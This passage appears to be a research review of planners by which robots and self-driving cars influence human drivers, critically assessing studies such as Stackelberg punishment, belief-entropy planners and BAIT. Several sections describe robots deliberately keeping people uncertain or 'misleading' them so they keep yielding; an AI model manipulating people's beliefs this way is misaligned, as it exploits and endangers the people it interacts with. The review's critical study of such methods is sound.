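| Final position, best of six guesses | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| Probability given to the true path | 13.4% | 4.8% |

The faulty network scores much better on the last measure. A network can score better on recordings by exploiting correlations, so accuracy alone can favor the network that is less safe to plan with. Tang and colleagues recommend rejecting any network that fails the timing test before comparing accuracy. They did not measure how many collisions the error would cause on real roads.

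A network can pass this test and still mistake correlation for influence. If two cars brake for the same light, one car's braking may help predict what the other does a moment later. The timing is possible, so the network passes. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that feeding an action into a predictive model doesn't establish how the world would respond to that action. A designer who makes a stronger causal claim should state the assumptions it needs.

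The same caution applies outside traffic. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*, recorded conversations between six people and an operator who spoke to them through a wheeled robot. They counted a movement of the robot as influential if knowing about it reduced the uncertainty about how far away the person would be next. This measure is called *transfer entropy*:

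influence = H(next distance | history without the movement) − H(next distance | full history)

People tended to step back after the robot had moved toward them and stopped, and to follow it as soon as it started backing away.

These reactions are plausible, but the measure only shows that the movements helped with prediction. The operator could see the person on a video call and may have moved the robot because the person was already shifting. Moving the robot at random times would have ruled this out. Jiang and colleagues had only about 15 minutes of data and left causal models to future work. Their definition also doesn't require the robot to gain anything, so an action that counts as influential under it may not meet Sagheb and colleagues' definition.

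### Searching for the driver who breaks the plan

Even a model that gets causation right may be wrong about a particular driver. In her 2017 thesis, Sadigh proposed looking for the smallest error in the driver's reward function that would make a plan fail, a technique called *falsification*. It assumes that the learned reward R_H differs from the driver's true reward by less than δ on every possible path. A computer then searches for the driver's actions that are worst for the car:

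minimize R_R(x, u_R*, u_H), subject to R_H(x, u_R*, u_H) > R_H* − 2δ

R_H* is the learned reward of the response the planner expects. The limit is 2δ because the learned reward may be δ too high for that response and δ too low for another, so the driver may prefer an action whose learned reward is almost 2δ lower.

In the speed example, once the robot has slowed to 20, the driver's learned reward at speed h is −50 − 2(h − 25)². The search can therefore consider any speed within √δ of the predicted 25. If h exceeds 28.66, the robot does worse than if it had left the driver alone, and the search includes such speeds when δ is above 13.4. At δ = 25, it also includes a driver who ignores the robot completely.

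Sadigh ran the search on two simulated maneuvers. A lane change stayed collision-free until δ reached 0.11, while an intersection crossing did so only until 0.025. Her reward functions use a different scale from the speed example. To find a realistic δ, she had a person choose between two paths 100 times and compared the answers with the learned rewards. She settled on 0.1, which is low enough for the lane change to stay collision-free but too high for the crossing.

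It is unclear how many errors this bound covers. The thesis calls 0.74 the confidence level, but it also defines the symbol for that value as the error the designer tolerates, which would make the confidence only 26 percent. As Sadigh points out, people's stated preferences may also differ from how they drive.

If the search finds a collision, the plan can lead to a crash with some driver within the bound. The plan may still be unsafe if the search finds none, because the search can stop at a response that is only the worst among similar ones. Sadigh suspected that this had happened at some values of δ in the intersection test. The method does not reduce efficiency while a plan passes, but if the plan fails, the car needs another way to decide what to do.

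### Lowering confidence in a model that predicts badly

A robot can also check its human model during the encounter. In her doctoral thesis, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bajcsy (2022) does this with the confidence number β from the driver formula. Her robots estimate β from how well the model fits what a person has just done. If the fit is poor, β falls and the predictions spread out.

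The driver in the made-up merge gets −1 for braking and −10 for a near-collision. The formula gives a 99.99 percent chance that the driver brakes when the car moves in if β = 1, and a 61 percent chance if β = 0.05. If the car assigns equal probability to both values, the overall chance of braking is about 81 percent, and moving in is worth about 2.1.

Suppose the car starts to move over and the driver holds speed. This is so unlikely under β = 1 that the car now assigns almost all the probability to β = 0.05. Trying again would be worth −0.8, so the car waits.

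In Bajcsy's work, a robot with β fixed at a high value made confident but wrong predictions and had a collision, while one with β fixed at a low value took large detours around people. A quadcopter that estimated β as it flew avoided a pedestrian who turned unexpectedly. When a pedestrian walked around a spill that the model didn't include, a robot that estimated β made only a slight detour.

Bajcsy applied the same idea to a simulated car merging into a roundabout. A fully cautious car stays out of every position from which the other driver could force a collision, so it abandoned merges even when the driver was making room. Her car treats fewer positions as unsafe while the driver cooperates and returns to full caution when the driver stops behaving as the model predicts.

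This keeps the efficiency that full caution would lose, but the car may detect the departure too late. If it has already entered a position that a fully cautious car would have avoided, returning to full caution can't guarantee a way out. Bajcsy also calculated the minimum time a robot would need to learn that its model doesn't fit someone. In one bookstore environment, this ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. A car at 10 meters per second travels 9 to 27 meters in that time.

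### Keeping a way out

A *reach-avoid game* deals with late surprises by requiring a safe continuation at every moment. The robot tries to reach a target without a collision, and an imaginary opponent chooses the person's actions to prevent this. The solution assigns a value V to each situation z:

V(z) = min{ g(z), max{ ℓ(z), max over u_R of min over u_H of V(z_next) } }

Here g is negative in a collision, and ℓ is zero or more once the robot has reached its target. V is therefore zero or more only if there is no collision now and the robot either has arrived or has an action that keeps V at zero or more whatever the opponent does. From a situation where V is zero or more, the robot can always reach its target safely.

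A robot that assumes its opponent may do anything physically possible will be extremely cautious. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) limits the opponent to actions that the robot still considers plausible. In the paper's example, a car doesn't know whether someone crossing the road is walking, at up to 2 meters per second, or riding a Segway, at up to 8. The car ignores the possibility of a Segway while its probability is below a threshold ε, and considers it again if the probability rises above ε.

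The situation z includes the robot's belief as well as everyone's position, so the game accounts for what the robot will learn. The robot may act to make the person reveal which type they are, as Sadigh's probing car did, but here it does so when it needs the information for safety. The opponent may also behave like a pedestrian for a while and then speed off. The method is named after this behavior.

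Hu and colleagues prove that the car can reach its target without a collision if V is at least zero at the start and the person never acts like a type that the car considers less likely than ε. They tested this in 1,000 simulated crossings with ε at 20 percent. In a second set of tests, they broke the assumption by letting the person act like types that the car considered only 5 percent likely.

| Planner | Failures, assumption holds | Average time | Failures, assumption broken | Average time |
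|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Ignores unlikely types, without the game | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Guards against every type throughout | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

While the assumption held, the game was as safe as guarding against everyone and took 25 percent less time. When the assumption did not hold, the game failed almost as often as the planner that ignored unlikely types, though it was still faster. The game saves time by ruling out some of people's actions, so its guarantee can fail when someone takes one of those actions. A smaller ε would protect against more of these people but make the car slower.

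### Influencing people only when there is a way out

In the crossing example, a person's type limits what they can do, and the car can't change those limits. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) let the robot's plan affect the range of actions open to the opponent. Their method, SLIDE, starts with a network that predicts several ways a person might move, given the robot's plan. The opponent can take any action within the range of the plausible predictions. The robot can therefore count on influencing the person only as far as its plan shifts the whole range.

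In a simulation, a person and a robot arm reached for two mugs and two bottles. The person avoided the kind of object the robot seemed to be moving toward, so the robot could get a mug by reaching for it early. If the person didn't switch to a bottle, the robot had to be able to stop or choose something else.

Over 1,000 trials, SLIDE reached an object in 1.9 seconds on average, compared with 2.6 for a robot that guarded against every action. It had 19 collisions and the more cautious robot had 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A robot with no safety method had 285. These results are good evidence that a robot can use its influence without giving up much safety, at least with the kind of person it has learned about. Preparing SLIDE took 61 hours of computation, compared with about 5 for the more cautious robot.

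The collisions also show that a practical system can fall short of the theory. The mathematical guarantee applies only to the exact solution, which takes too much computation when 39 numbers describe the situation, so Pandya and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate it. Some trials may also have started in situations where no safe option existed.

SLIDE relies on the kind of conditional prediction that Tang and colleagues criticized. The resulting error may be small in this test, because Pandya and colleagues describe only the simulated person as switching objects in response to the other arm. If the robot in the training data never adjusted to the person, its later movements carried no information about what the person had decided. In recordings of real traffic, both drivers adjust, so a car using SLIDE could rule out dangerous reactions that would still be quite likely if it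 made its maneuver.

A "safe" interaction here can still leave the person worse off. The game avoids collisions, but the person still loses the mug they wanted. A car could likewise slow a driver down for miles without violating the constraint. Sagheb and colleagues add that both games assume people will always react to the robot in the same way.

### Robotaxis in service

The evidence for these safeguards comes mostly from simulation, and none of the studies tested them in a robotaxi carrying passengers. The closest connection to a commercial service is the 2021 work by Tolstaya and colleagues, five of whom worked at Waymo. They evaluated predictions on recorded drives but did not report whether Waymo's cars use those predictions to choose maneuvers, or whether the cars move in before another driver has begun to yield. So their results can't show that robotaxis in service rely on others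 to yield.

Counting how often people brake for robotaxis wouldn't show whether the cars influence them either. A car that moves in only after someone has made room would have a very high count without having influenced anyone. Better evidence would come from comparing similar encounters in which the car sometimes moved first and sometimes waited, and recording how hard the other driver braked and how often the car had to abandon the maneuver.

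## 2023–2025: influence that fades as people adapt

The safeguards developed from 2021 onward deal with one encounter at a time, but a driver who meets the same car every day may learn how to avoid braking for it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues had already warned of this in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019).

### A bridge with room for one car

In the online game, a participant and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started nearer the bridge had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. Each played 20 rounds and started nearer in half of them.

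Eighteen participants met a cautious car, which entered the bridge when it had the right of way but backed off if the person drove on anyway. Sixteen drove onto the bridge at least once when it was the car's turn, and all 16 did it again. One explained that "the other car was completely submissive". Only 32 percent of the group called their own driving fair.

The other 37 participants met a car that retaliated. If someone took its turn, the car spent the next round crossing so slowly that the person earned very little. Cooper and colleagues call this a *Stackelberg punishment*. The car still maximizes its own reward as the leader, but with a cap θ on the follower's reward:

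maximize R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)), subject to R_H(u_R, u_H*(u_R)) ≤ θ

Without the cap, the car would always take the bridge first, even when the person had the right of way. If its only objective were to hurt the person, it would block the bridge indefinitely. With θ set at 2 cents, the car blocked the person for about 18 seconds before moving on. It returned to the normal rules once the person followed them.

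Their payoffs suggest that a participant earned about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by letting the car go. Taking the car's turn gained a participant about 2 cents but lost at least 8 in the next round. Fourteen of the 31 people who tried it on this car never did it again, compared with none of the 16 in the other group (p = 0.0016). One participant wrote that the gain was "quickly lost in the next round as the car went agonizingly slow".

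This is good evidence that people quickly learn what a car will let them do, and that retaliation can change their minds. But the car also honked at people who took its turn and throughout the punishing round, so the experiment can't fully separate the horn's effect from the delay's. The punishment worked because people could predict it, and Cooper and colleagues had noticed that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car was behaving that way.

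*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also supports making a car's behavior depend on the driver's. In a virtual-reality simulator, people had better experiences with such a car than with one that always yielded or never did.

### Twelve meetings with the same car

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people would also learn to work around a car designed to influence them, which Cooper's cautious car was not. The paper appeared at a robotics conference in 2023.

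The car used the leader-follower planner from 2016 and treated each meeting as a new game. Its reward favored slowing the participant down, while participants earned points for progress and lost them for leaving the road or crashing. Everyone met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout, in mixed order. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, where they watched the start of each meeting and chose whether to yield or try to pass.

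The online participants passed the car significantly more often in their last meeting than in their first (p < 0.001). This held for the highway and the intersection but not for the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded from the start. The ten drivers made significantly more progress by the end in all three settings. On the highway, for example, some learned to expect the merge and went around the car.

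The paper doesn't report standardized effect sizes, but they can be calculated from its t values. Measured in standard deviations of the individual changes, the average rise in progress was about 0.8 on the highway, 1.0 at the intersection and 1.8 at the roundabout. These effects are large, but a sample of ten people is too small to estimate them precisely.

Some of the rise may have come from practice. The drivers had trained until they reached expert-level scores, but with no other car on the road. No comparison group met a car without an influence planner, so the drivers may partly have been learning to drive around any other car. Either way, the planner kept predicting that drivers would respond as they had at the first meeting, and its predictions got worse.

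### Making the robot harder to read

Sagheb and colleagues proposed that the robot vary its behavior so that people can't settle on a way around it. They tried three versions:

- **Noise.** The robot adds small random changes to its planned actions, within a safety limit.
- **State entropy.** The robot earns a bonus for following a path unlike its earlier ones.
- **Belief entropy.** The robot earns a bonus for keeping the person unsure what it is trying to achieve, for instance whether it cares about avoiding a collision.

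For the third version, the planner assumes that the person updates a belief b about the robot's reward function after each meeting. It then maximizes:

R = R_R + λ · H(b_next)

Here the robot earns a bonus for raising the entropy of the person's belief about it, whereas the probing car of 2016 earned one for lowering the entropy of its own belief about the driver. The robot becomes less predictable so that people keep yielding predictably. This is the opposite of what legible motion aims for, and Sagheb and colleagues say openly that the robot may "mislead" people.

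The made-up merge shows why this can work. Braking lowers the driver's reward by 1 and a near-collision lowers it by 10. Suppose that when the driver holds speed, the car either backs off or merges anyway. A driver who knows that the car always backs off will hold speed every time. A driver who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it will merge anyway expects to lose 5 by holding speed and 1 by braking, so they brake. They brake even when the car would have backed off, because they can't tell in advance what it will do.

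In this example, the driver would yield if the chance of the car insisting were anywhere above 10 percent. The entropy bonus is largest at 50 percent, so it can make the car insist more often than it needs to. If the driver's penalty for a near-collision were only 1.5, they would hold speed even at 50 percent, so uncertainty keeps people yielding only when guessing wrong would be bad for them.

### Simulated drivers and a drone

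Sagheb and colleagues first tested the three versions and the original planner with five kinds of simulated driver. One imitated how participants drove in their first four highway meetings, and another imitated their last four. A third chose a best response to the car, a fourth expected the car to repeat its average path from the last three meetings, and a fifth kept a belief about the car's goals. The belief-entropy car slowed all five kinds significantly more than the original planner or the noisy car did.

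The two imitations are the closest to real people, but they are based on people who had encountered only the original planner, so they can't show how anyone would adapt to an unpredictable car.

The researchers then tested the idea on 11 people who walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower. On each trip, a drone flew across the person's path and tried to cross first. The original planner's drone always backed away once the person came within a fixed distance. The belief-entropy drone switched at random between a longer and a shorter backing-away distance. Each person made 25 crossings with each drone.

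The belief-entropy drone spent significantly less time flying backwards (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001), which the researchers took as a sign that people yielded more. But the measure also depends on the drone's settings. A drone that waits until someone is very close before giving way will reverse less, even if nobody changes how they walk. The test also assumes that crossings are independent, and its 327 degrees of freedom are more than 11 people with 25 crossings each would provide.

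The study is even weaker evidence that influence fades. The original drone reversed for longer in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, but the reported p of 0.09 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.18.

### A model in which the rule can change

In 2025, Sagheb and colleagues built a more general planner around the same problem. LILI, the learning method from 2020, already let a partner's strategy z change between encounters, but the rule for those changes stayed fixed. The new framework adds a hidden quantity φ for the rule itself. (This φ has nothing to do with the angle in social value orientation.) The human model has three parts:

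u_H = π(x, z)

z_next = g_s(x, u_R, u_H, z, φ)

φ_next = g_l(x, u_R, u_H, φ)

The first line gives the person's action under their current strategy, such as driving defensively. The second gives their next strategy under the current rule, such as "become defensive when the car moves in". The third changes the rule, which might become "speed up when the car moves in" after enough merges.

The robot observes x and the person's actions but not z or φ, so the problem is a MOMDP, like the table-carrying problem of 2016. The system is also underactuated, since the robot can change z and φ only through its own movements. The robot keeps a belief over z and φ and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward across all the encounters.

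Suppose a car will meet the same driver 20 times. Each sharp merge earns the car 5 points but has a 20 percent chance of permanently changing the driver's rule, after which the driver keeps the car out and it earns nothing. Each gentle merge earns 3 points and never changes the rule.

A planner that treats the rule as fixed predicts a total of 20 × 5 = 100 from sharp merges but actually earns about 25. Gentle merges would earn 60. A planner that models the change earns slightly more, about 63, by merging gently 17 times and sharply in the last three meetings, when too few remain for the driver's cooperation to be worth protecting. Long-term planning can therefore make a car merge gently, but only while the planner predicts enough further meetings with the driver.

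### Where the earlier planners fit

Sagheb and colleagues show that earlier methods follow from this framework once a designer simplifies it.

The 2016 planner is the special case in which z equals the car's own planned actions and φ is dropped. The driver then knows the plan and gives a best response to it. Since the car also knows its own plan, nothing is hidden, and the MOMDP becomes the 2016 planner's nested optimization.

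LILI follows from keeping z as the partner's strategy, holding φ constant, and assuming that the robot will learn every hidden quantity at the next step, an approximation called *QMDP*. Under that assumption, the robot has no reason to probe, so it can plan as if its best estimate of the strategy were correct.

| Planner | Current strategy z | Rule φ | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
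| 2016 driving planner | The car's own plan | Left out | Nothing hidden |
| LILI | Partner's strategy | Never changes | One best estimate |
| Belief-entropy drone | Person's reward function | Person's belief about the drone's reward function | Looks one belief update ahead |
| Full framework | Person's strategy | Changes with experience | Full belief over z and φ |

This helps show what each method leaves out, but the full framework also has a fixed part. The rule φ changes according to g_l, which itself stays the same. A designer has to supply g_l, or at least a set of candidates for it, so the framework can represent a driver who gets tired of yielding only if the designer has included that kind of change.

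### Simulated people who change their rules

The first simulation of the full planner shows how much g_l matters. The simulated driver began as a follower, responding to the car. If the car had merged in front of the driver in more than three of their last six meetings, the driver switched to leading and expected the car to respond. After a crash, the driver went back to following.

Over 100 meetings, the driver made significantly less progress with the full planner than with the 2016-style planner, while the car had fewer collisions and earned a higher reward (p < 0.001 for each). The full planner's φ represented whether the driver was leading or following, which is what changed in the simulation, so the test shows only that modeling a change in people's rules helps when the model is right.

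In the simulation, a crash made the driver defensive again, so a planner with a low enough collision penalty could benefit from causing one. The full planner had fewer collisions here, but that result depends on the penalty as well as on the model.

In a second set of simulations, Sagheb and colleagues compared the full planner with Parekh and Losey's successor to LILI. The tasks were chasing a target around a circle, passing another car, and reaching for the same object as a partner. In each task, 50 simulated partners each interacted with the robot 100 times. The full planner influenced them significantly more often in all three tasks (p < 0.001). When partners changed their rules, Parekh and Losey's method had to learn their behavior again. Both planners had access to the partner's position, which usually revealed the current strategy, so the comparison mainly tested how well they handled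 the changing rules.

### Twenty drivers, 180 encounters each

The 2025 paper also includes the drone experiment, with the same 11 people, as an example of a simplified planner. In its new experiment, 20 college-age participants drove in a simulator alongside three cars: one with the 2016-style planner, one with the same planner plus noise, and one with the full planner. Each person met each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection.

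The full planner limited participants' progress the most and earned the most reward in both settings. It also had fewer collisions than either alternative at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

The paper again reports no standardized effect sizes. The percentages below, each calculated from an F value, are the share of the variation explained by the choice of planner after removing general differences between drivers and between meetings.

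| Measure | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's progress | F = 97.7 (14%) | F = 25.9 (4%) |
| Car's reward | F = 21.0 (3%) | F = 19.8 (3%) |
| Collisions | F = 8.6 (1%) | F = 75.2 (11%) |

Most of these effects are modest, even though every p value is 0.003 or lower. The tests have 599 degrees of freedom, so they apparently treat the 600 meetings as independent, which overstates the certainty, as in the tower study.

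The tests also compare averages over all 30 meetings, so they support the claim that the full planner slowed people down more but don't directly show that its influence lasted. The paper's evidence for lasting influence is its plots and its examples of early and late meetings, such as one in which the car still crossed the intersection first after 30 trials.

In a survey, participants rated the full planner's car as harder to predict than the other two and said they changed their driving more in response to it. All three cars had the same reward function, with no bonus for being unpredictable. The unpredictability may have come from planning around people who adapt, though the solver's random sampling may also have contributed. The noisy car was easier to predict, presumably because a car can wobble a little and still merge at the same point every time.

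### One session, opposed goals

These experiments are short for studies of long-term influence. In *Long-term interactions with social robots*, Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues reviewed 120 studies and counted an interaction as long-term only if the same people used a robot for more than three sessions across three consecutive days. Cooper's participants played 20 rounds of a game, and Sagheb's drivers met each car up to 60 times, apparently in a single session. A commuter who meets robot cars for months might forget between drives what they had learned, or might get much better at avoiding the cars.

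The tasks also gave people a strong reason to resist, since they earned points in both driving studies by finding a way around the car. People have less reason to resist a robot that hands them a mug so that it's comfortable to grasp, and its influence might last indefinitely. None of these studies compared the two situations. The results therefore support only the claim that influence tends to fade when people lose something by yielding and can find a way not to.

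Testing whether a car will yield is also less risky in a simulator, where a driver can only lose points, than on a road, where they could crash. Real drivers might therefore test an unpredictable car less often and keep yielding to it for longer. They might also take fewer chances with a predictable car, in which case its influence would fade more slowly than it did in the laboratory.

Some evidence from roads suggests that drivers take advantage of cautious cars. In a Dutch field test with 18 participants, *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022) found that people accepted smaller gaps around cars they could recognize as automated. Using recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars, *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) found that drivers cut in with a median gap of 7.58 meters in front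 of a Waymo car, compared with 9.57 meters in front of other vehicles nearby. However, gaps below 5 meters were less common in front of the Waymo car.

This fits the idea that people expect the car to make room, but there are other explanations. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo car were typically going about 7 kilometers per hour faster than it, compared with about 4 for drivers who cut in front of other vehicles, so a short gap would have widened again sooner. Alhuraish and colleagues matched the speed of the vehicle behind but not this difference. They also point out that Waymo cars tend to leave more space ahead, which could affect which gaps people accept. Each recording lasts about nine seconds, so it can't show whether a driver had learned anything from earlier encounters.

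The full planner would also be hard to use in traffic, because the computation grows quickly with the number of people. If a robot considers ten combinations of strategy and rule for one person, it has to consider 1,000 for three people. Even Cooper's bridge game, reduced to 16 arrangements of two cars, produced a decision tree with 2.6 million nodes. Sagheb and colleagues tested their framework with only one person at a time and left open which simplifications would work for several. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), written in part by four people who had worked on the framework, criticizes the framework for its heavy computation and for relying on unpredictable behavior that makes people trust the robot less.

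## 2026: holding influence without losing trust

The unpredictable cars and drones of 2022 and 2025 kept people yielding by leaving them unsure what would happen next. Mun and colleagues designed their BAIT controller, from July 2026, to keep that influence without losing people's trust. It estimates what a driver expects the car to do and, from one merge to the next, either leaves the driver unsure or makes clear what the car will do.

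### Estimating what the driver expects

BAIT tracks the same two kinds of hidden quantity as the 2025 framework. The driver's momentary strategy z is a set of weights, mainly on making progress and avoiding a collision, and it can change within seconds. The driver's belief φ about whether the car will yield changes slowly and carries over from one merge to the next. It is 0 if the driver is sure the car won't yield and 1 if the driver is sure it will. In BAIT's human model, drivers care more about progress when φ is near 1, but care more about safety and give way when it is near 0.

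The driver's actions depend on φ only through z, so they reveal little about it. BAIT therefore also uses the car's own driving as evidence, on the assumption that a car that cuts in closely teaches people not to expect it to yield. At each time step it updates a running estimate b:

b_next = 0.75 · b + 0.25 · y

Here y is how willing to yield the car seems, based on its latest movement. If b starts at 0.8 and the car cuts in for three steps, with y = 0 at each, b falls to 0.6, then 0.45, then 0.34. BAIT uses this evidence only when the car is ahead of the driver and within 25 meters. It combines both kinds of evidence in a *particle filter*, which keeps 20 guesses of φ, each with 50 guesses of z, and gives more weight to guesses that fit the observations.

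Mun and colleagues report that the filter was accurate with real drivers. Because nobody can observe what a driver believes, they compared the filter's output with reference values calculated from the recorded drives. That calculation pulled φ toward the same estimate b that the filter uses, so the close match is weak evidence that φ describes what people were thinking.

### The influence cost and the trust cost

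The planner scores the belief that each plan would produce, using two costs:

C_infl = w_e · (1 − H(φ))² + w_d · φ²

C_trust = w_e · H(φ)² + w_d · (1 − φ)²

H(φ), the entropy of the driver's belief, peaks at 1 bit when φ = 0.5. The weights w_e and w_d are 0.8 and 0.2 in the influence cost, and 0.9 and 0.1 in the trust cost, so each cost depends mostly on how certain the driver is and only slightly on what the driver expects.

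| Driver's belief φ | Entropy | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sure the car insists) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 1 (sure the car yields) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The influence cost is lowest when the driver thinks there is about a one in three chance that the car will yield. The trust cost is nearly the same for a car that always yields and one that always pushes in, so "trust" in the formula means clarity. It doesn't measure whether people trust a clear but pushy car.

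A number β between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

C_belief = β · C_infl + (1 − β) · C_trust

At each step, the planner generates 100 random sequences of five actions and predicts how the driver would act and how the driver's belief would change in response to each. It then averages the sequences, giving more weight to those that score better on its objective. Each step takes about 0.11 seconds because the planner predicts from only its average estimate of the driver instead of considering every possibility.

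A risk constraint excludes plans that are likely to end in a collision or a failed merge. If a plan's average task cost plus one standard deviation exceeds 2.5, the planner adds a penalty of a billion. A plan with an average of 2.0 passes if its standard deviation is 0.4, but not if it is 0.6. This gives less protection than the reach-avoid games because it relies on the driver's predicted behavior instead of the worst plausible behavior. If all 100 sequences exceeded the limit, they would all receive the same penalty, and the belief cost would determine which one the planner chose.

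Mun and colleagues tested a transparent version with β fixed at 0, a pure-influence version with β fixed at 1, and a version that switches between the two. The switching version follows this rule between merges:

- It uses β = 1 if fewer than 60 percent of the last five merges succeeded, or if its estimate of φ is above 0.7.
- It returns to β = 0 once neither condition holds.

The switching car therefore never combines the two aims within a merge. Its transparent mode also tends to switch itself off. The trust cost is lowest at φ = 1, so the better this mode works, the sooner φ passes 0.7 and the car goes back to keeping the driver uncertain. Mun and colleagues plan to replace the switch with a β that changes gradually.

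### Thirty drivers and three controllers

Thirty people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each went through 20 merges in a row with each controller, and the researchers balanced the order of the controllers across participants. In every merge, the robot car started ahead and tried to enter the participant's lane. Participants rated each controller from 1 to 7.

| Median rating | Transparent | Switching | Pure influence |
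|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Discomfort | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The switching car held drivers back significantly more than the transparent one (p < 0.01), and drivers got further with the transparent car as the merges went on. The difference between switching and pure influence was not significant (p = 0.811). Mun and colleagues call these two equally effective, but failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. To support that claim, they would have needed to decide in advance how small a difference would be negligible, as Nikolaidis and colleagues did when they compared trust ratings for the table-carrying robot. In BAIT's simulation, drivers got significantly further with the switching car than with pure influence (p < 0.001), so a smaller difference among people is quite plausible.

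Switching produced a modest but significant gain in trust over pure influence (p = 0.0128, against a corrected threshold of 0.0167). The switching car's median trust score was 3, one point above pure influence, two points below the transparent car, and still below the middle of the scale. Participants also found the switching car harder to anticipate than the transparent one, with medians of 4 and 6 respectively (p = 0.003).

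The trust rating came from a single statement, that the participant trusted the car "to behave safely during our interactions". *TGLD* (2025), which tested another trust-aware planner, had 36 drivers pull over after each lane change to fill in a questionnaire about trust in automation. Measuring trust that often could show whether trust in BAIT drops when the car changes modes.

The study also didn't include a human driver for comparison, so we don't know how people would have rated one who merged in front of them. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) made this comparison with an earlier planner by Sadigh and colleagues. Pairs of participants drove in virtual reality, believing they would meet only each other, but the planner drove the other vehicle in half the trials. Participants described the automated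 car as unpredictable, although its designers hadn't rewarded it for unpredictability.

Participants in the BAIT study also did not encounter any earlier influence planner. Mun and colleagues left out the belief-entropy planner because it had held simulated drivers back about as much as pure influence did (p = 1.000). In claiming that BAIT earns more trust than earlier methods, they therefore assume that people would have rated the belief-entropy planner much as they rated pure influence.

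### A demonstration with two real vehicles

Mun and colleagues also ran the switching controller on a Polaris GEM, a small electric vehicle, while a person drove a second GEM. The robot vehicle merged in ten repeated encounters, and the driver consistently yielded. The test shows the controller runs fast enough for a real vehicle.

The study provides much less evidence about influence. The researchers didn't report a comparison with another controller, so the driver might have yielded to any car that merged from ahead. They also didn't report trust ratings. The encounters took place in a scaled-down version of the merge, and a satellite receiver with a ground station removed the uncertainty about position that a car would face in ordinary traffic.

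### Does predictability govern influence?

To find out whether influence comes from uncertainty or from seeming assertive, Mun and colleagues simulated a car that aimed to be both clear and assertive:

C = w_e · H(φ)² + w_d · φ²

Over the 20 merges, simulated drivers advanced 1,963 units with this car, 1,958 with the transparent yielding car and 1,534 with the pure-influence car. The researchers concluded that "predictability, not belief direction, governs influence".

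But they had programmed the simulated driver in a way that largely guarantees this result. The driver becomes cautious when the entropy of the driver's belief is above 0.75, which means φ is between about 0.21 and 0.79. If the entropy stays below 0.70 for six steps, the driver becomes aggressive. This happens when φ is above 0.81 or below 0.19, so a driver who is sure that the car will push in reacts like one who is sure that it will yield.

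That rule conflicts with BAIT's own human model, in which an assertive car prompts people to give way. It also conflicts with the made-up merge example, where a driver who is certain the car will move in is best off braking.

The cost formula raises a second doubt. With the weights from the trust cost, the assertive car's cost is 0.93 if the driver is unsure (φ = 0.5) but only 0.10 if the driver is sure that the car will yield. If a driver starts near φ = 1, the car can change that belief only by moving it through intermediate values, where the cost is high, and a planner that looks only five steps ahead may not attempt this. The "assertive" car may therefore have left some drivers convinced that it would yield, which would also explain why the first two distances are so close.

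Evidence from people is mixed. In 2022, drivers learned to go around the merging car, which suggests that a predictable, assertive car can lose its influence when people have another way past. But the retaliating car at the one-lane bridge worked because it was predictable. Testing the assertive variant with real drivers would provide better evidence, but Mun and colleagues did not do this.

Waymo has already moved its robotaxis in this direction. In WUKY's broadcast interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), *Wall Street Journal* reporter Katherine Bindley says the cars used to let the other driver go first when both reached a four-way stop at the same time. Now, a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to go first. The company told her it had made the cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars can disrupt traffic. The interview gives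 no figures on whether other drivers now yield more often.

### How much trust does open influence need?

A driver can know a car's policy exactly and still be unsure what it will do at the next meeting. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, used this to design influence without secrecy. *Bayesian persuasion* is a model from economics in which a sender publicly commits to a rule for sending signals, and a receiver who knows the rule decides how to act on them. Here the sender is a car at an intersection, and the signal is a short nudge forward. The driver can cross without checking or wait until the way is clear:

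| Driver's payoff | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Driver crosses without checking | −3 | 1 |
| Driver waits until clear | 0 | −1 |

Drivers start out believing there is a 20 percent chance the car will go. Waiting is better for them only if that chance is at least 40 percent, so without a signal they cross.

How far a nudge changes their belief depends on their trust θ, a number from 0 to 1:

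belief = (1 − θ) · 0.2 + θ · (probability from Bayes' rule)

Even a nudge that proved the car was going would raise the driver's belief only to 0.2 + 0.8θ. This reaches 40 percent when θ is 0.25. No signal can persuade a driver with less trust than that, so the car should yield.

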